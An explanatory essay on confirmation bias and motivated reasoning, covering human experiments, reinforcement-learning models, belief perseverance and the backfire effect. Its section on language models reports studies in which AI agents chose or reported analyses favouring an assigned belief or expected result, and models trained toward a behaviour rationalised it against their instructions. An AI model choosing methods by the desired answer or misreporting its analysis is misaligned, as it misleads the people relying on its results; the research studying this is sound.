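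This can happen even if neither of them wants a particular answer. But each needs good grounds for their opinion of the wiring, and a wish may have influenced that opinion too. In Little's model in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, people with different directional motives reach different conclusions about whether the media are biased. A disagreement about sources can therefore result from motivated reasoning, as well as being an alternative explanation to it.

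### Experiments that try to separate the two

People may expect one candidate to win an election but hope that the other does. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, selected participants so that about half expected their preferred candidate to win and about half expected the other candidate to win. Participants rated who was likely to win on a 100-point scale, read about polls that favoured either Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, and then rated it again.

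The 811 people in the analysis moved more towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. They also moved more when the polls contradicted their expectations, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. However, many were nearly certain at the start and had little room to become more certain. Bayes' rule also predicts some asymmetry. At a probability of 0.9, evidence that doubles the odds adds about 5 percentage points, while evidence that halves them subtracts about 8.

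Tappin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 370 people who had started closer to the middle. The typical person moved 3.1 points after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. Whether the polls matched their expectations made no detectable difference (1.8 points when they did, 2.0 when they did not). This suggests that some of what looks like confirmation bias is a preference for good news, though the effect is small on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured only how beliefs changed, so people may still favour their expectations when they search for evidence or judge its quality.

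The researchers could not choose whom participants wanted to win, so trust in the polls remains a possible explanation. Suppose supporters of both candidates thought pollsters were biased against their side. A favourable poll would then be more surprising than an unfavourable one, and supporters would be right to give it more weight.

Random assignment deals with this problem. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* summarises an experiment with 1,400 Americans, who were more likely to accept information that suited a group the researchers had assigned them to. If the assignment was random, the groups differed in prior knowledge only by chance. In 2024, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto instead measured people's priors directly. That addresses the most obvious alternative explanation to a wish, but a person's prior for a conclusion does not capture what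 they think of the source or the method.

In 2002, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had some participants use the four-card selection task to test a rule that implied they would die early. These participants chose the two correct cards far more often than those testing a harmless or welcome rule. Most people can evidently look for counterexamples when they hope to find one. But the participants may also have thought the threatening rule improbable, so the result does not completely separate the effect of their wishes from that of their prior beliefs.

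*The Fake News Effect* (2020), by Michael Thaler, describes an experiment designed to make people's priors irrelevant. Participants first give a median estimate for some fact, meaning a figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher or lower than this figure. They consider both messages equally likely to be true, so receiving one gives them no evidence about whether its source is honest. Participants nevertheless tended to trust the message that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. Ordinary confirmation bias cannot explain this result, because neither message agrees with the prior more than the other. The design does depend on people reporting their medians correctly.

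Researchers can also use problems with a correct answer. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand compared people's political beliefs after new information with what Bayes' rule required. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct figure, which is further evidence against the idea that skilled reasoners are more biased. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, mention a simpler case, in which Christine Exley and Judd Kessler found that people made basic addition errors when the wrong total led to a more pleasant belief, even though no prior belief about the world justifies a wrong sum.

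Little and Nunnari wanted a test for realistic political information, for which nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. They used the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order of information does not affect the final belief. If a wish changes how people read the information that follows, the wish should affect their final belief more when it comes before the information than when it comes after.

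In their first experiment, participants read reasons for and against real US ballot proposals and learned which party's supporters tended to favour each one. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice as much influence on how they would vote as a reason in favour of the proposal. But it had no more influence when it came before the reasons than when it came after. People may have treated the endorsement as useful information about whether the proposal was good.

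In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Answers collected during the experiment suggest that about half of this increase arose because people who knew they would argue in favour drew more favourable conclusions from the same mix of information.

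Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty alone, which fits Tomaino's finding that people resist persuasion less when they see no point in arguing back. Little and Nunnari's first experiment is evidence against the idea that party loyalty makes people read the arguments unfairly, but it does not rule out every effect of party loyalty. A wish of fixed strength multiplies the odds by the same amount whether it comes first or last, so a test of order cannot detect it.

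### Whether closer scrutiny can be rational

People who examine contrary evidence more closely may still reach reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that someone who looks hard at an unwelcome study often discovers a real alternative explanation for its result. The person now knows of that explanation and would be wrong to ignore it. Scientists likewise spend more time on results that conflict with a well-supported theory, because they are most likely to find an error or make a discovery there.

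One objection is that a conclusion can fit a person's evidence and still be poorly founded, if the person chose which evidence to look for based on a wish. Kelly's argument is strongest for people who do not realise that their scrutiny was one-sided. People who do realise it, like the engineer who examined only the contrary findings, should also discount the welcome studies they did not check.

In 2023, Kevin Dorst defended the stronger claim that a rational person can expect their scrutiny to strengthen their view when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is unclear how a rational person should respond to it. Without ambiguity, conservation of expected evidence seems to rule this out. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument knows what to think, but someone who searches and finds none can't be sure whether the argument is sound or they missed something, so they should change their mind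 less. Each search can make the person more accurate on average, yet a long series of searches through opposing arguments will predictably move them away from the other side. This would make some polarization rational, but a wish could still determine which arguments a person chooses to search.

### What "motivated" could mean for a language model

It is unclear whether language models want anything, so researchers have used instructions or training to give them a reason to favour one answer, then observed how they handle the evidence.

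Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on political motivation, including the one on the energy law, with ten models but gave the models no political identity. The models' answers did not vary across the conditions as people's had. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons. The result is weak evidence about motivation, since a request to justify its party affiliation is unlikely to affect a model that has none.

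*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more polarized in the messages they endorsed when researchers told them to answer as a left- or right-leaning social media user. A model might do this just by predicting what such a user would say, without treating any evidence unfairly.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how an assigned identity affects data analysis. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as one for or against immigration, and told them all to analyze the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing views reached different estimates of immigration's effect on support for the welfare state. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views.

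According to the agents' records, the two sides had almost identical results in the first round and moved apart as they decided what to try next. Each side then chose final results that favoured its assigned belief more than its average result in the last round did. One agent found that immigration went with lower support for welfare and accepted the result. An agent with the opposite belief got nearly the same result, but suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them.

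That adjustment may well have been sensible, and reviewers found no major errors in most of the analyses. But a smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents had received a belief, not a wish, and they could legitimately have combined it with the data and reported the result as a posterior. Instead, they reported the result as an estimate from the data alone, so a reader who shares the belief would count that belief twice.

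A reward in training is closer to a wish than to a prior belief, because it can favour an answer regardless of the evidence. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that models trained to favour certain behaviour produced plausible justifications for it when their instructions called for the opposite.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, studied the beliefs agents already had, without giving them an identity or a reward. All four models thought it much more likely that alcohol causes throat cancer than that COVID-19 vaccination does. Yang then asked them to analyze 20,000 invented health records and decide whether an exposure caused the disease. The numbers stayed the same whether the exposure was labelled alcohol or vaccination.

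In one set of records the exposure caused cancer, and in another it had no effect. An agent could find the right answer in both by adjusting for differences that existed before the exposure. Also adjusting for later doctor's visits and use of medicines hid the real effect in the first set and created a false one in the second. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on this mistaken analysis.

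| Model | Real effect, alcohol | Real effect, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second set of records makes this informative. An agent might have believed that later doctor's visits matter for vaccines but not for alcohol, but that belief would have led it to adjust for them with vaccines in both sets. GLM-5.2 instead made the mistake more often for vaccines when adjusting hid an unexpected harm, and more often for alcohol when adjusting created an expected one, so its choice of method depended on the result. Gemini shows the same reversal, but its 8% is only four of 50 runs.

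Claude also worked longer when the right analysis gave an unexpected result. In the records with a real effect, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands after first running that analysis if the label was vaccination, and 1.1 if it was alcohol. In the records with no effect, the two averages were almost equal. The models had good reason to doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer, so extra checking was reasonable. Their doubt could also justify a cautious conclusion, but not the use of a worse method.

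Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but defines the term as handling evidence in ways that favour a conclusion the prior supports. The more usual definition requires a wish, and the experiment shows confirmation bias without showing whether anything like a wish caused it. A researcher could test this by training copies of a model to prefer different answers while keeping their priors the same, which is hardly possible with people.

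GPT-5.6 Sol never based its answer on the mistaken analysis, and Yang's reading of its records suggests that it often kept to a fixed rule regardless of the results. The same model was among the most easily misled in Xiao and Yu's search experiment, so a model that is even-handed with the data it receives can still search poorly.

Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2. In the records with a real effect, it always concluded that alcohol was harmful, but it concluded that vaccination was harmful in only 12% of runs. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when Yang said the question was about the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when Yang also pointed out that the visits and medicines came after the exposure.

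## Learning more from confirming outcomes than from disconfirming ones

In most of the experiments so far, people or AI agents judged a body of evidence once. Many everyday beliefs form more gradually, as a person repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and sees how each one turns out. If the person gives some outcomes slightly more weight than others, the differences can add up to a large error.

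### A simple model of learning from outcomes

Suppose an engineer buys a batch of parts every week from one of two suppliers. A colleague at another factory buys from the other supplier and reports how that batch turned out. A good batch counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The engineer keeps an estimate of each supplier's quality and adjusts it after every batch:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

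The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the outcome. With an estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, a good batch raises the estimate to 0.6 and a bad one lowers it to 0.4. This is one of the simplest models in reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards.

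A good batch from the chosen supplier or a bad batch from the rejected one suggests that the engineer chose well, while a bad batch from the chosen supplier or a good batch from the rejected one suggests the opposite. In this model, confirmation bias means having a higher learning rate for the confirming outcomes than for the disconfirming ones.

Suppose both suppliers deliver good batches half the time, and the engineer has a rate of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for disconfirming ones. If the engineer keeps buying from the same supplier, the estimate V for that supplier settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

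0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.75. For the rejected supplier the two rates are swapped, which gives V = 0.25. The estimates keep fluctuating around these values, however many batches arrive. The engineer ends up believing that one supplier is three times as good as the other, although they are identical and the first choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, derive the general result, which is simplest in odds. If an option pays with probability p, and the confirming rate is b times the disconfirming rate, then for someone who always chooses that option

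V ÷ (1 − V) = b × p ÷ (1 − p)

For an option the person always rejects, the odds are divided by b instead. In Little's model of motivated belief, a wish also multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Here, though, the direction of the error depends on which option the person happened to choose, so the error doesn't require the person to have wanted either one.

### Experiments on chosen and rejected options

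In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in two experiments with 20 people each. Participants made 192 choices between pairs of symbols, and each choice won or lost them a point. In some pairs, both symbols won half the time. In others, one won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the rest, one won 83% of the time and the other 17%, but these odds were swapped halfway through.

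In the first experiment, participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose. The learning rates that best explained their choices were higher for wins than for losses. This could be confirmation bias, or people could simply learn more from good results than from bad ones.

The second experiment could distinguish learning more from good news from learning more from confirming outcomes, because participants also saw what the rejected symbol would have given them. People who learn more from good news should also learn more when the rejected symbol wins. Instead, participants learned more when it lost, which confirmed their choice. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes explained their choices better than a model that distinguished only wins from losses. It also did better than a model with four separate learning rates, after a penalty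 for the extra complexity.

The researchers then compared the more biased half of each group with the less biased half. The two halves did equally well when the odds stayed the same, but the more biased participants were slower to switch when the better symbol became the worse one.

Palminteri and Lebreton's 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports the same asymmetry across tasks and species. Lefebvre and colleagues describe an experiment by Valérian Chambon and colleagues in which people learned more from wins than from losses when they had made the choice themselves, but not when a computer had made it for them. They also cite a study of heart surgeons, who learned more from their own successes than from their failures, but showed no such preference for their colleagues' successes.

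Johannes Schubert and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model playing similar games also learned more from better-than-expected outcomes of its own choices than from worse-than-expected ones. For options it had not chosen, it learned more from worse-than-expected outcomes. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt did not present the outcomes as the result of the model's own choices.

### Whether a habit could explain the results

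Researchers infer learning rates from people's choices, but people may repeat a choice out of habit, whatever its outcome. If someone keeps choosing a symbol after it leads to a loss, a model that leaves out habit can fit this behavior only with a low learning rate for losses.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the problem by simulating people who learned equally from every outcome but had a habit of repeating choices. Fitting the usual model to the simulated choices wrongly indicated a confirmation bias. Sugawara and Katahira then ran a version of the 2017 experiments with 143 people in each condition. The familiar asymmetry appeared when they left habit out of the model, but disappeared when they included a habit that built up over many choices.

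They also reanalysed the 2017 data. The asymmetry disappeared in the experiment that showed only the chosen symbol's result, and became much weaker in the other. Palminteri and colleagues had considered habit, but only as a tendency to repeat the most recent choice.

Palminteri's reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), pooled nine experiments with 363 people, including data from the critics. Accounting for a gradually built tendency to repeat past choices made the estimated bias smaller, but the bias remained in the combined data and in most of the experiments.

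That analysis works only if the combined model can separate habit from biased learning. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that it can't do this reliably with the amount of data these experiments collect. When they fitted the combined model to simulated people who had a habit but no bias, the estimates still showed a bias in nearly every experimental design. In one design, the false result disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, while real participants usually make 200 to 400.

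They therefore devised a stricter test, in which the measured bias had to be larger than the false bias the model would produce for unbiased people with the same habits. Five of ten published experiments passed, or four when the researchers measured the bias relative to a person's overall speed of learning. The 2017 experiment that showed people the results of both options passed on both measures, but the one that showed only the result of the chosen option failed on both, as did the two experiments by Sugawara and Katahira. Across all ten experiments combined, the bias was clearly larger than habit could explain.

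The evidence therefore supports a real asymmetry, but a smaller and less consistent one than first estimated. Some of its apparent harm may come from habit, which Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed also makes people slower to switch when the better option changes.

An apparent bias in learning may also arise because people learn faster at some times than at others. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found a preference for learning from wins in a gambling task, even after allowing for habit, but the preference disappeared when the model let learning rates change over time. The study could not establish which explanation was right, because the simpler model fitted 55 participants better and the model with changing rates fitted 54 better.

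### How confidence affects the next piece of evidence

In 2020, Max Rollwage and colleagues studied what happens after a choice by recording the magnetic fields produced by people's brain activity. During the recording, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and said how confident they were. They then saw more dots moving in the correct direction and answered again. The new dots therefore supported participants who had been right and contradicted those who had been wrong.

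When participants were confident in their first answer, their brain activity reflected supporting evidence more strongly and showed almost no processing of contrary evidence. This suggests that they gave contrary evidence too little weight. Under Bayes' rule, confident people should change their minds less often but still give contrary evidence its full weight.

Brain activity measures that weight only indirectly. People who were already sure may also have paid less attention to the second set of dots because they expected it to make no difference. That can be a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people who are confident and wrong unlikely to notice their mistake.

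### Good news about one's own risks

Tali Sharot and colleagues found a related asymmetry in 2011. Participants estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as getting Alzheimer's disease or being robbed. After each estimate they saw how common the event was among people like them, and later estimated their chances again. They changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

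Learning more from risk figures that are better than expected than from those that are worse would be a preference for good news, not confirmation bias, since both kinds of figure contradict the person's first estimate. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the effect was a statistical artefact. One difficulty is that a person's own risk can differ from the average risk, so comparing them does not always show whether the news is good or bad.

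Suppose someone thinks 40% of people get a certain disease, but estimates their own risk at 20% because they are unusually healthy. They then learn that the average is 30%. The experiment counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than their own estimate, but it is good news because the disease is rarer than they thought. If their health still reduces the odds by the same proportion, their own risk should fall to about 14%. The experiment would record this correct response as a failure to learn from bad news. Since people often consider themselves less at risk than average, such cases can make unbiased people look optimistic.

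Shah and colleagues produced the asymmetry in simulations of unbiased people. They then ran five experiments, compared the answers with what Bayes' rule required, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the simulated asymmetry depended on the particular values Shah's team had chosen. They also reanalysed the data, corrected for what they saw as flaws in the experiments, and again found a preference for good news.

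In 2022, Jason Burton, Shah and colleagues reported three preregistered experiments with 300 people, using neutral events. They still found asymmetries, which a preference for good news cannot explain, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. The dispute is not settled, but the standard task is poor evidence for either side. Designs such as Thaler's, which make people's priors irrelevant, provide better evidence that people favour good news.

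### When the bias leads to better choices

Biased estimates are less accurate, but they can lead to better decisions. Suppose one supplier delivers good batches 65% of the time and another 35%. An unbiased engineer's estimates settle at 0.65 and 0.35, a difference of 0.30. If an engineer instead learns three times as fast from confirming outcomes as from disconfirming ones, and nearly always buys from the better supplier, the estimates settle at about 0.85 and 0.15, a difference of 0.70.

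The larger difference helps if the engineer sometimes chooses carelessly. Models of learning usually assume that people choose with some randomness and make fewer mistakes when the options seem further apart. At one plausible level of randomness, the engineer picks the better supplier 82% of the time if the estimates differ by 0.30, and about 97% of the time if they differ by 0.70.

Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners that always saw the results of both options, using many combinations of payoffs. They compared learners that gave more weight to confirming outcomes with one that averaged all past results, which is the best method when choices contain no randomness and payoffs are stable. Without randomness in choices, the averaging learner earned about 0.2% more. At three increasing levels of randomness, the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more.

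These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the bias, because the researchers used the best pair of learning rates for each level of randomness, which a real learner would not know. The benefit also disappeared when choices were almost completely random, since the learner's estimates then barely affected its choices. An unbiased learner who chose more carefully could do just as well as a biased one.

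A strong bias can also preserve a mistake. Someone who chooses the worse option inflates its odds by b and deflates the better option's odds by b. If they always choose the option that seems better, the mistake can persist when

b² > odds of the better option paying ÷ odds of the worse option paying

For the two suppliers, the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the mistake can persist if b is more than about 1.9. With b = 3, an engineer who starts with the worse supplier can come to rate it at 0.62 and the better one at 0.38. A run of unusual results may eventually correct this, but it could take a long time. The mistake is most likely to persist when the options are similar, which is also when it does the least harm.

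When the payoffs changed during the simulations, biased learners still earned more on average if their choices were random enough. Biased participants in the 2017 experiment were slower to switch their choices, but the payoffs switched in only a quarter of the pairs, and a learner can lose on those and still gain overall. When Lefebvre and colleagues simulated the whole experiment, most participants' learning rates were close to the rates that earned the most, given how randomly each person chose.

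The benefit holds in fewer cases when people see only the results of their own choices. A learner who gives extra weight to wins overestimates every option they try. If wins count three times as much as losses (b = 3), options that pay 30% and 10% of the time seem to pay 56% and 25%, so the difference grows from 20 points to 31. But options that pay 90% and 70% of the time seem to pay 96% and 88%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 9. When wins are common, it is better to learn more from losses.

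In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated the evolution of 1,000 learners that started with random learning rates and habits. In each generation, the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. After 200 generations, a tendency to learn more from wins than from losses had evolved in every stable environment except the one where wins were most common. There, a tendency to learn more from losses evolved in 64% of runs. A habit of repeating choices evolved much less consistently.

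These results show that the bias can be useful, but that alone doesn't explain why people have it. Lefebvre and colleagues note that people seem to show the same bias whether wins are rare or common, rather than adjusting it to suit their situation. The researchers suggest that the bias may have helped early humans, who often had to decide quickly, more than it helps people who have time to think.

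### Groups of biased learners

When several people face the same choice, they can learn from one another's results. Someone who tries an option the others have rejected gives them information they would otherwise miss. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups of up to 20 learners who chose between two options and saw everyone's choices and results.

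Groups whose learning rate for confirming outcomes was three times their rate for disconfirming ones usually earned more than unbiased groups. The exceptions were single learners when wins were moderately common, and groups of fewer than four when wins were very common. The best ratio of the two rates was between 2 and 3.

A ratio of 9 harmed small groups when wins were common. With options that paid 90% and 70% of the time, unbiased learners in pairs ended with an 85% chance of choosing the better option, compared with 69% for strongly biased learners. In many of the strongly biased pairs, one learner settled on the better option while the other did not. The worse option still paid most of the time, so a learner who favoured it kept getting apparent confirmation.

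Larger groups coped better because at least one learner was more likely to be trying the other option. In groups of five, the chance of choosing the better option was 84% without bias, 95% with a ratio of 3 and 87% with a ratio of 9. When wins were rare, even a strong bias did not split the groups, because learners who chose the worse option soon got worse results than they expected. Splits also disappeared when learners chose more randomly and so tried both options more often.

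These learners only observed one another's results, so the simulations do not test the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that bias helps groups by giving each side an advocate. The learners also had the advantages of seeing every result and facing payoffs that never changed. People in real groups often don't see every result, because they tend to hear mostly from those who made the same choice. If all members favour one option, the group may then get little more information about the alternative than a single person would.

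## How people keep a belief after contrary evidence

The simulated learners adjusted their estimates after every outcome without having to explain any of them. People usually look for an explanation when a result contradicts a theory, and how much of the theory they keep depends on the explanation they choose.

### Seven responses to a contrary result

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theory. The table illustrates each one with an engineer who believes that a worn cutting tool is causing defects. The factory replaces the tool, but the next inspection finds as many defects as before.

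| Response | What the engineer might do | Change to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the result | Leave the inspection report unread | None |
| Reject it | Say that the inspectors miscounted | None |
| Exclude it | Say that these are scratches, and the theory was only about parts of the wrong size | None |
| Hold it in abeyance | Admit that the theory can't explain the result yet, but expect that it will | None |
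| Reinterpret it | Say that the new tool must have worn out within days | None |
| Adjust the theory at the edges | Decide that poor lubrication causes some defects but worn tools cause most | Small |
| Change the theory | Decide that lubrication was to blame all along | Complete |

Five years later, Chinn and Brewer (1998) found in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* that the list generally held up. They added an eighth response, in which people say they aren't sure whether the data are valid.

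The responses on the list are not always mistakes. The engineer is right to reject the result if the inspectors did miscount. Even holding a result in abeyance can turn out well. In the 1740s, calculations from Newton's theory of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity, then found in 1749 that the calculations had been too rough and the law needed no change.

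### When blaming an assumption is correct

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a theory alone. For example, an engineer who thinks a tool is causing defects might predict that they will stop when the tool is replaced. To make that prediction, the engineer must also assume that the new tool is sound and that inspectors count the defects correctly. Philosophers call such assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to beliefs in general. He held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

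Bayes' rule shows how much the inspection result should lower confidence in the theory and in the auxiliary hypothesis that the new tool is sound. Suppose the engineer gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis a probability of 0.6, and that the two are independent. The result could not occur if both were true, and it is equally likely in the other three cases.

| Worn-tool theory | New tool is sound | Probability before | Probability after |
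|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The remaining three cases had a total probability of 0.46, so the engineer divides the probability of each by 0.46. The probability of the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while the probability that the new tool is sound falls from 0.6 to 0.13. This calculation fully accounts for the contrary result, though an observer might think the engineer was making excuses.

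Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that beliefs can survive contrary evidence for purely rational reasons. Psychologists often attribute this persistence to mental shortcuts or motivated reasoning. The philosopher Mandelbaum takes the opposite view to Gershman, arguing that people change their beliefs in ways that maintain a "psychological immune system" and do not resemble Bayes' rule.

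The arithmetic can't settle this dispute, because the result depends on the two priors. If the engineer had examined the new tool and was 99% sure it was sound, the same inspection result would have reduced the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.08. Anyone defending a person who blames an assumption must therefore show that the assumption was doubtful before the result came in.

### Telling a repair from an excuse

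An engineer who blames an assumption for each failed test should still lose some confidence in the theory each time. In the example, if the theory is true, the test can fail only if the assumption is false, which has a probability of 0.4, so the failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for the theory. Suppose the engineer runs two more tests, each relying on a new and equally doubtful assumption, and both fail. The odds on the theory fall from 9 to 3.6 after the first failure, 1.44 after the second and 0.58 after the third, which is a probability of 0.37. An engineer who finds a plausible excuse each time and goes back to a probability of 0.9 is dismissing evidence, even though each excuse would be reasonable by itself.

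An engineer who concludes from an unwelcome reading that a gauge is probably faulty should not trust the same gauge when it gives a welcome one.

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a further test based on whether a repair leads to new predictions. If the engineer says that the new tool is faulty, anyone can check it for damage under a microscope. If the engineer says only that something else must have gone wrong, there is nothing to check. Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates results already known.

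The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain observations that seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. Uranus was not moving as the theory predicted, so he calculated where a planet pulling on it would be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody could confirm that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

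Both of Le Verrier's proposals predicted something new, so neither was merely an excuse when he made it. They differed only in what the searches found. Lakatos's test therefore takes time to apply, and it has no deadline. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating line of research might recover, so someone could defend a failing theory for years.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after someone has withdrawn or refuted the evidence for it. It is easiest to identify as an error when an experimenter invented the evidence.

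Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested in 1975 whether people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones in 25 pairs. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10 right. The experimenters then explained that they had set these scores in advance, regardless of the answers. Participants who had received high scores still rated their performance, and how well they would do in future, higher than those who had received low scores did.

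A likely reason people kept their beliefs is that they had thought of explanations for the scores, and they still had those explanations after the scores were withdrawn. A wish to think well of oneself cannot explain why the beliefs lasted, because participants with low scores kept an unflattering belief, and people who had only watched the session also kept their impressions of the participants.

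In a 1980 study by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. After learning that the cases were invented, participants still tended to believe the relationship they had read about, especially if they had written an explanation of it. These explanations were poor evidence, because people in the other group could explain the opposite relationship just as easily.

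The 1975 experiment also included a fuller debriefing, in which the researchers explained belief perseverance and how it might affect the participants. This mostly removed the participants' false impressions of their own ability.

### Memory for contrary information

Early experiments suggested that people also keep a belief by forgetting the evidence against it. In 1943, Jerome Levine and Gardner Murphy reported that students remembered passages about communism better when the passages agreed with their views, though they tested only ten students.

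A 1999 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and colleagues found that, on average, people remembered information they agreed with only slightly better than information they disagreed with. The results varied greatly between studies, and the advantage was weaker in later ones. In Eagly and colleagues' own experiments, people remembered both kinds of information about equally well. The researchers proposed that people argue with an unwelcome message as they read it, and that the effort helps them remember it.

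The closer scrutiny that leads people to discount contrary evidence may therefore also help them remember it, along with their reasons for rejecting it. This doesn't conflict with Kuhn's finding that people misremembered evidence as fitting their theories, because someone can remember a great deal of contrary information and still misremember what it showed.

### The backfire effect

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. They gave students mock news articles, some of which included a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion in 2003, and the correction cited an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it. This became known as the backfire effect.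 Nyhan and Reifler did not find it for every topic, and a later experiment in the same paper did not consistently reproduce the Iraq result.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive political claims for which a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired.

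In a 2019 study by Brendan Nyhan and three other researchers, correcting false claims by Donald Trump made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him. Nyhan has since argued that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last. He says corrections usually help, but their effects fade and people keep hearing the false claims.

Some researchers use the word "backfire" in a different sense. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a measure that takes the amount of a false claim's influence that a correction removed and subtracts the amount that remains. A negative result counts as a backfire, so a correction that removed a third of the claim's influence would have backfired, even though it moved people in the right direction. Some of the disagreement about whether corrections work is therefore about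 whether they should reduce false beliefs or eliminate them.

### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known story of a group keeping its belief comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, the leader of a small religious group, had predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither arrived. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group's devotion had saved the world, and the members began eagerly seeking converts.

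The message was a reinterpretation of the failure, in Chinn and Brewer's terms. It would also fail Lakatos's test, because a world that the group had saved would look the same as one that was never in danger. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict and try to reduce it. Winning converts would reduce this discomfort by making the belief seem more widely shared.

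*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses archival material to challenge the book's account. Kelly concludes that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts ceased. Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available only in early 2025. An article on the history site Bunk describes Kelly's evidence that the researchers and their hired observers interfered with the group. Riecken quickly gained high status in it, and members called him "Brother Henry". The researchers may therefore have partly caused some of the behaviour described in the book.

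The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly's work exposes many ethical breaches, but that not everyone thinks it completely overturns the study's conclusions. Psychologists have also tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments, so the theory does not depend on this case alone. But the book is no longer a reliable example of people becoming more committed to a belief after it is clearly refuted.

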